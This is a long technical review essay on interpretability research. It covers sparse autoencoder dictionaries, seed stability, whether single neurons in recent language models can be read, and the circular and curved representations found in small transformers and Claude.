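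### Whether any dictionary size is the right one

Splitting might stop at some dictionary size, where each latent would match one feature of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such a size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, leaves nothing out and contains only units that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early open language model.

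They first moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding a latent improves the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, it carries information that the smaller one lacked. If adding it makes them worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. Latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to improve it, so small dictionaries are incomplete. The dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 that were this dissimilar to everything in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

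The group then tested whether the latents in a large dictionary could be broken down. They trained a second autoencoder to rewrite the dictionary's 49,152 directions as sums of directions from a list of 2,304. It used an average of four of these for each original direction. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

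Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes, like those in Olah's note on composition. If a model has separate features for three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have one latent for each colour and each shape, while a larger one can have nine, one for each combination. In the larger dictionary, a blue square activates one latent instead of two, so training favours the nine combined latents even though the model has no feature for blue squares. The autoencoder has turned a compositional code into a localist one. A researcher reading the dictionary will conclude that the model stores each combination separately.

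The short list explained only 55% of the variance of the 49,152 directions, so the breakdowns were far from perfect. GPT-2 may well have something specific to Einstein besides the general parts. The group studied only two models and none of the very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, so the size is partly the researcher's choice.

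### The same data with different random seeds

If an autoencoder's latents reflect features of the model, the autoencoder's random starting weights should have little effect on them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents of the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other autoencoder.

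For Pythia-160M, a small open model, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% of about 131,000 latents were shared. The threshold was not especially strict, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45°. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a researcher who trained only one autoencoder could easily have missed it.

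Agreement increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, like those for Sonnet, agreed more than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement between small sparsity-penalty dictionaries for GPT-2. The Sonnet dictionaries were far larger, which would tend to reduce their agreement.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the latents that do not reappear from one training run to another. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near this average. Most had a match in nearly every run, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

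The group compared removing some of the stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the unstable latents being active less often. Removing the stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. The unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as fragments of words. Their directions changed from run to run but stayed within roughly the same part of the space. Individual latents in that part reveal little about the model, although the space they cover together may be a real property of it.

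This makes the seed problem less serious for common features than one would expect from the 30% figure. It also means researchers need several runs to know which latents to rely on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that measuring a dictionary's performance cannot replace these runs, because good performance does not guarantee that the same features will appear again.

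### Readable latents in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the method on networks with no learned computation to find. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. In other versions, they kept the trained token vectors or used the models as they were before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise each time it appeared.

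They trained autoencoders on all of these and sampled 100 latents from each. A language model described each latent based on the examples that activated it most strongly. The language model then saw texts with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on the marked words.

In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and the control scored close to chance. Among the smallest models, the random networks scored worse than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A good score for a label therefore does not show that the model learned what the label describes.

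A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds only to "bridge", and the label "the word bridge" will be correct. The noise control removes this regularity, and the labels fail. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the random networks, latents responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract.

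Heap and colleagues do not rule out that autoencoders find more in a trained model than in a random one. The Golden Gate latent is a good example of what training can add, since there is no reason to expect a random network to give similar vectors to the bridge's English name, its Japanese name and a photograph of it. But researchers have examined few of Sonnet's millions of latents individually in this way, and an average score across all of them cannot replace that examination.

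### What the method is good for

The best evidence that some latents reflect the model's own computation comes from changing them. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and forced a latent for addition to a high value. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. They had labeled the latent by looking at when it was active, and the label correctly predicted the effect of activating it on an input where it was normally inactive.

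Steering has two limits as evidence. The group held the addition latent at five times its usual maximum and the Golden Gate latent at ten times, values the model may never produce by itself. A direction that mixes two features will also steer the output towards both, so successful steering does not prove that the direction is one of the model's own units.

Ablation, which sets a latent to zero, avoids the extreme values. The group gave Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and ablated each active latent in turn to measure how much this changed the model's score for "sad" compared with "happy". The latents for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effects. Latents for the words "be" and "alone" were also strongly active but had less effect. The sadness latent became active before any word for sadness had appeared, so it seems to be an intermediate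 step between John's remark and the answer.

*Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are useful when researchers don't have a list of concepts to start with. An auditor could use one to look for unexpected properties of the input that bias a model's decisions, and a medical researcher could look for unknown predictors of a disease. The paper accepts that autoencoders may do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, because a probe trained on examples of that concept is more direct.

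Most of the problems above need not rule out using the autoencoder to find ideas to test. A latent with gaps can still suggest an idea, which the researcher can then test on new data without the autoencoder. Training with another seed would have suggested different ideas, but this matters little except as a reason to try several seeds. However, defending the autoencoder in this way means giving up the original hope of a complete list of what a model represents, because a tool for finding suggestions cannot show that a concept is absent.

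In their late 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as a standard tool with systematic failures. Newer designs reconstruct activation vectors better than those using the original penalty, but they do not reliably perform better on practical tasks. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable the latents are across seeds, and consider it unresolved whether the method recovers a model's true features, if the model has any.

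Some researchers now train the language model together with the autoencoder and keep the dictionary's directions nearly at right angles to each other, so that each activation vector has only one sparse description. This makes the features easier to recover, but they are features of a model that has been changed to fit the dictionary.

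## Whether single neurons in current language models can be read

Researchers turned to feature dictionaries largely because single neurons in language models had seemed nearly impossible to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

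A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI did little better that year with GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote an explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons, or some 5,200, were interpretable.

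In October 2026 Cammarata reported much higher figures. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reported similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

### Two poles for each neuron

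A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Most current language models use gated neurons, which compute two dot products with the incoming vector x and multiply them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z σ(z).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. When g · x is 3, the neuron's activation is about 5.7 if u · x is 2 and about −5.7 if u · x is −2. When g · x is −3, the same values of u · x give activations of only about −0.3 and 0.3. So the neuron is strongly active only when its gate, g · x, is well above zero, and its activation then has the same sign as u · x.

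Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, work out what makes the neuron activate positively or negatively. At high activations, the neuron nearly multiplies the two dot products, so it activates positively mainly in response to the direction u + g and negatively mainly in response to u − g. These directions are roughly at right angles, so the inputs that drive positive activations may be unrelated to those that drive negative ones.

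Counting poles separately is therefore reasonable, but it makes neurons look less polysemantic. For example, a neuron that responds to tax law at one pole and birdsong at the other is polysemantic under the older definition, but in Cammarata's audit it would count as two poles that each respond to one topic.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, units and tests. As thezvi points out, nobody has measured a like-for-like jump from one to the other.

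Cammarata has removed one of these differences by going back to GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, he used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 of its neurons and found that about 70% have just one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample that size is only about four percentage points. The network is the same as in 2023, so nearly all of the gap must come from better tools and a more lenient standard. In 2023 an explanation lost points whenever it failed to predict an activation, whereas a neuron can count as having one main meaning even if it also has offshoots that the main meaning doesn't predict.

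Whether a neuron seems to respond to one thing or several depends largely on whether one includes its weaker activations. Suppose a neuron reaches a maximum activation of 10 on a million tokens. Its activation might be above 5 on only 200 of them, while the top 1% would include 10,000 tokens. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Someone who reads the 200 tokens would see only the Titanic, while someone who reads the 10,000 might see all three. In the sets of neurons he has examined more closely, he finds that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted, but he says these samples are small.

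Some apparent mixtures come from poor tools. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to unrelated text as well, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The tool did not reveal this because it used only the text before the activation. Another neuron, in a frontier model, responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they contained "pr" words.

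A description of a neuron can also be broadened until it covers several concepts. Cammarata, who says that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found, mentions one for feeling vindicated when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. I know of no language with a single word for this feeling, and two careful people might disagree about whether it is one concept or three joined together.

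Cammarata's answer is that little hangs on the exact count, and that it matters more why things share a neuron.

### Testing the descriptions

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues relies less on such judgements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. When they kept only the 320 strongest neurons in each layer for each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

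If the model hardly needs weak activations, a label that fits only the strong ones still covers most of what the neuron does. But a small average rise in loss can include large rises on a few tokens. On a loss of 2.0, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058, which could be a small change on every token or a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred. The paper also describes restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where both dot products are negative. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so these activations are usually small, and a rule that keeps only the largest will tend to drop them.

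To find out how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

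AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the group tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- The group ablated the neuron and put back the activations that a model predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
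- Agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text seldom resembles what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be active. The written texts are better evidence, because nobody could produce them by only summarising the examples already found.

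### How many neurons a model needs per token

All of these sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLP blocks. For each model, inneratom-ai measured the smallest number of neurons it could keep without the loss rising by more than 2.9%.

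Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The other dense families followed the same pattern, though less steeply:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
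|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading the labels of those 286,000 neurons for one token, at ten seconds each, would take a person 33 days without a break. Part of the increase may come from the test itself, because larger models start with a lower loss. A limit of 2.9% allows a loss of 3.0 to rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2.0 to rise by only 0.058.

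The follow-up also qualifies the original figure of 320 neurons in 4,096, or 7.8%. That figure excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. When the shared expert's neurons are counted, inneratom-ai calculates, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, 12% are enough.

Mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually easy to read. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router chooses fewer experts. But when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by similarity instead of by router choice in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore comes from how the router sorts the tokens. This need not be a problem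 in normal use, since the router is part of the model, but a neuron's label might fail if unusual text caused the router to send different tokens to its expert. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

### Circuits made of neurons

Most questions about a model concern one choice it makes, and explaining that choice may take far fewer neurons than explaining its whole prediction. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that carries out an identifiable step. To find one, researchers can estimate each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the slope of the answer's score with respect to that activation. If a neuron has an activation of 4 and the slope is 0.5, removing it should lower the score by about 2. Researchers then keep the neurons with the largest contributions, remove the others, and check whether the model still behaves the same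 way.

In November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues at the AI lab Transluce found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons could be as small as those made of sparse autoencoder latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. This does not conflict with the figure of 286,000, because choosing between "is" and "are" is only a small part of predicting a token, which also requires working out that a verb comes next.

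Shabalin and Piotrowski found single neurons inside learned dictionaries too. They examined 13 published transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both point in almost the same directions as those of one neuron. Neuron features made up a minority of each dictionary, but in late layers they accounted for more than half of all latent activations, and for 82.8% in the largest Gemma 3 model.

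Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders from different random seeds. In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared with another seed, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. They conclude that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP block. This conclusion fits the smaller dictionaries better than the larger ones, because with a million latents, 22,000 reappeared and fewer than half of those were neuron features.

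Neurons did worse on narrow concepts. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent responded most strongly to the right phrase about three quarters of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. In a newer mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the best neuron did so 20% of the time. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but clearly harder across their full range of activations. Neuron features were also rare in early layers, which agrees with the conclusion of *Finding neurons in a haystack* (2023) that the first quarter of a model's MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

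### Reading what a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still have a consistent effect, because it always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at which words this vector makes more likely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not include the name.

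In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. The fact is distributed, much as a person is in Hinton's family-tree network, but a researcher can still read the individual neurons.

A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons could be used to detect harmful text and steer models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.

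### Where superposition might remain

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemantic neurons. Even if people could read every neuron, a model might still use superposition in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) says she thinks that a well-trained model working near full capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that compression is much more necessary in the stream. In GPT-2 XL, for example, all 307,200 MLP neurons write to a stream of 1,600 numbers, or 192 neurons for each number, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. A single layer has 6,400 neurons and does not have this bottleneck.

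She also argues that if both the stream and the neurons used superposition, interference would build up at every step, and she doubts that a network would gain enough from the extra features to justify correcting the errors. Her other reason is that VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into simpler parts, found fewer working parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. This count is weaker evidence, since a method can miss parts that are rarely active, just as Sonnet's dictionaries missed many London boroughs.

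Models can store more facts than they have neurons without mixing unrelated features in the same neuron, because facts can share neurons. For example, 63 neurons can represent 1,500 kinds of car.

A proof by Zhou and Klindt also gives a reason to expect readable neurons. If activations cannot be negative and large ones are penalized, the best code aligns each neuron with a single underlying variable. With two independent features and two neurons, a code rotated by 45° would need one neuron to go below zero for one of the features. Adding a constant to keep that neuron from going negative would make it active even when neither feature is present, which adds to the penalty. Gated neurons can be negative, so the proof does not apply to them directly, but it may help explain why they seem easier to read when researchers count each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

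### Objections to the October essay

IBTimes UK quotes Neel Nanda as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His complaint that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely applies to the 90% figure, which depends on someone deciding what belongs together. It applies less to the companion paper's tests, where a vague description should predict activations badly. A weakness of those tests is that they group activations by function, so texts with different subjects can count as one mode.

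Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4% remain unexplained, that is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles, more than enough to include something an auditor would want to know about. Cammarata replies that each neuron explained makes the others easier to explain, just as each answer in a crossword limits what the others can be. This is a good reason to expect the unexplained share to shrink, but it gives an auditor no way to tell whether the last unexplained neurons are harmless.

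The AI researcher Jacob Hilton objects that the meaning lies in how neurons combine. Circuits and modes are attempts to study these combinations, and the verb circuit shows that this can succeed, although the researchers had chosen the behaviour in advance. Shone and Dunlap came closer to a real audit by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This method requires a trustworthy earlier version of the model, which an auditor may not have.

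Chris Potts criticizes the essay for offering no rigorous evaluation. The companion paper partly addresses this with numerical tests and a comparison with random directions. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the results depend on which texts the group used, and asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns a model must learn from the prompt itself, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A model is most likely to surprise people in these situations, so a description that works only on ordinary text would fail where an auditor needs it most.

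Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes a stricter way to measure what neurons respond to. To find neurons that respond to a "for" loop in Python code, he generates one set of prompts that contain such loops and another in which the word "for" appears in a different role, such as in a comment. Subtracting one set's average activations from the other's removes the response to the word itself. He divides the difference by how much each neuron normally varies, repeats the measurement with new prompts to see how much the result changes, and shuffles the labels to see what chance would produce. The resulting measurements have a unit and a margin of error, which Cammarata's percentages lack.

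Other researchers can now check many neurons themselves. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced in November that the site had published 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim directly with a labelling study.

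## Networks that add by rotating around a circle

Even if researchers can interpret every neuron in a network, the neurons may together carry out a method that nobody would have written. The best-understood example is a small transformer that adds numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out nearly all of what this network does.

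In this kind of addition, called modular addition, the count starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and uses trigonometry to find the answer.

### From numbers to angles

The network has one layer, with 512 neurons in its MLP block. It receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes just before 6. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

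For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a as the point on a circle at angle wa, which means that it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), and it does the same for b. It then combines them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The score for a possible answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

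This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights and compute the score as a dot product. It does all this for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

The method is easier to follow on a clock with seven hours. Suppose a = 5 and b = 4, so the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4°. The two numbers are at 257.1° and 205.7°, which add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after a full turn. That is the angle for 2. The scores are:

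| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38. Adding a second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because numbers that are close together on one circle are far apart on the other.

With 113 hours, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The right answer scores 1, but some wrong answer always scores 0.998, so a little noise could push it ahead. If the network's five frequencies all counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, which is 16 hours away, would score about 2.6. The right answer scores highest at any frequency from 1 to 56, so someone who had guessed the method would still have to look inside the network to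 find out which five it uses.

The usual ways of labelling neurons would work badly here. For example, the five numbers that most activate a direction representing cos(wa) for k = 42 are 0, 35, 43, 70 and 78. Someone who saw only that list would probably call the direction polysemantic, even though the numbers are next to one another on the circle.

### How the group checked the explanation

The group first noticed that almost everything in the network rises and falls regularly as a or b increases. This suggested that the network represents numbers as positions on circles, but the group also needed to show that it uses those circles to add. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores almost entirely use ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. For each direction, the corresponding cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in activity.

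For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. When the group replaced these neurons' activations with the formulas' values, the loss rose by only 3% and no answers changed. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. When the group removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than random guessing.

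This is much stronger evidence than a label that fits a neuron's top examples, because the formulas can replace the network's computation. The explanation still leaves out 79 neurons that no single-frequency formula fits well. It also took a lot of manual work, even though the network has only one layer and performs one task.

For about the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network memorised their answers. The circular method formed over the next 8,000 passes, but test results did not reveal it because the network still failed on new pairs. It began to get them right only when weight decay, which Hinton had also used, removed the memorised answers. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

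### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. Some networks used the method above, which the group calls the Clock. Others placed the numbers on circles in the same way but combined them by a different method, which the group calls the Pizza.

The Clock has to multiply a value for a by a value for b. Attention can do this because it multiplies what it copies from a token by a weight that depends on the tokens. The group also trained a network without this ability, in which attention always gave each token the same weight. This network averages the two points, which gives the point halfway between them.

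On the seven-hour clock, the pairs 5 and 4, 6 and 3, and 2 and 0 all add up to 2. With k = 1, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is at an angle of 231.4° and a distance of 0.90 from the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 3 is at the same angle but only 0.22 from the centre, and the midpoint of 2 and 0 is on the opposite side, at 51.4°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

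Doubling the angle makes the two ends of a line agree, since 231.4° and 51.4° both become 102.9°, the angle for 2. ReLU neurons can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and each absolute value takes just two neurons. The score for c is then about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, while a Clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance between them. The scores of the network without normal attention followed the Pizza pattern. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

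The weakness on opposite pairs is serious when the network uses only one circle. The Pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right with just its main circle. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

As with the XOR networks, a researcher could not tell which method a network used just because it answered every pair correctly. Finding the circles was not enough either, since both networks have them. A researcher who stopped there might easily have assumed that every such network was a Clock.

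The method a network used also depended on its design. As the group gradually restored normal attention, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some seem to have used both at once. Among networks that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed the group's strict test for circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the group did not work out how these networks add.

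### Asking a model how it adds

One can also ask a language model how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared such an explanation with the computation itself. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model released in October 2024, as it added 36 and 59. They replaced its neurons with 30 million easier-to-read units from a transcoder and traced which units influenced which others.

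The model computed the sum along two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits. On this path, a unit that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated units for answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. The estimate can be rough because only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. For example, 95 is the only such number from 88 to 97.

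When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found no such step when they traced the model's computation, and they found the same units active in this conversation as in the plain sum.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model may have learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe how they add, but had to learn to add without such guidance. If so, its explanation describes how people usually add and need not match its own computation.

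The tracing is incomplete, so the model may also carry the 1 somewhere. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only a small part of the computation. But they have good evidence that the model uses the last-digit unit. The unit was also active in a list of references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the group replaced the unit with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

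This unit responded to journal references, tables of astronomical observations and sums. In every case the group examined in detail, it was adding 6 and 9. Someone who saw only the variety of text might well have concluded that it was polysemantic.

### Circles for days and months

Adding last digits is modular addition on a clock with ten hours. Days of the week and months of the year also repeat, and language models represent them in circles that resemble those in the small networks. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found these circles in two open models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

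The two coordinates of a two-dimensional feature could be separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation of the axes gives coordinates that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition. If one coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 0.6, the other has to be 0.8 or −0.8, and both coordinates are active at most points.

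To test whether models use the circles, the group asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, while Mistral correctly answered 31 and 125. The group then moved the model's representation of one day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. The answer depended mainly on the point's angle on the circle.

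GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only eight of the 49 day questions correctly, about as many as guessing would produce. A model can therefore have the circle without being able to use it for this task.

### A curve that measures the length of a line

Models also use curves to represent some quantities that do not repeat. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of a fixed width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

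After the second layer, the average activation vectors for lengths of 1 to 150 characters form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. A curve keeps the vectors a similar size and neighbouring lengths similar, while separating lengths that are further apart. If the vectors lay along a straight line, those for long lengths would have to be very large for neighbouring lengths to be distinguishable, and the rescaling before each block would remove much of the difference. Giving each length its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

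The model can also compute with the curve by rotating it. It has a second curve for line width. Certain attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part, rotate one curve so that each length aligns with a slightly greater width. The dot product of the two is then large when the line is almost full. A single head would barely distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances from the end of the line.

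The group confirmed that the curve matters by changing it. They gave the model a line of 42 characters where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the vector for 42 with the average vector for another length could change whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions raised the loss mainly where a line should end.

A simpler test, a linear probe, would have been misleading. Such a probe can be accurate even when the model represents length as a curve that gradually moves in one direction while twisting in others. The probe could predict the number of characters with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, and one could easily take this to mean that the model represents length along a single direction.

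The neat shape may also hold only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a language model's representation of line length with an ideal helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The fit had an R² of 0.69 for lengths of 20 to 150 characters, but 0.18 for lengths of 20 to 300. When the model was retrained to follow the helix more closely, it misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for a model trained directly on the task.

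### What a circle does to a feature dictionary

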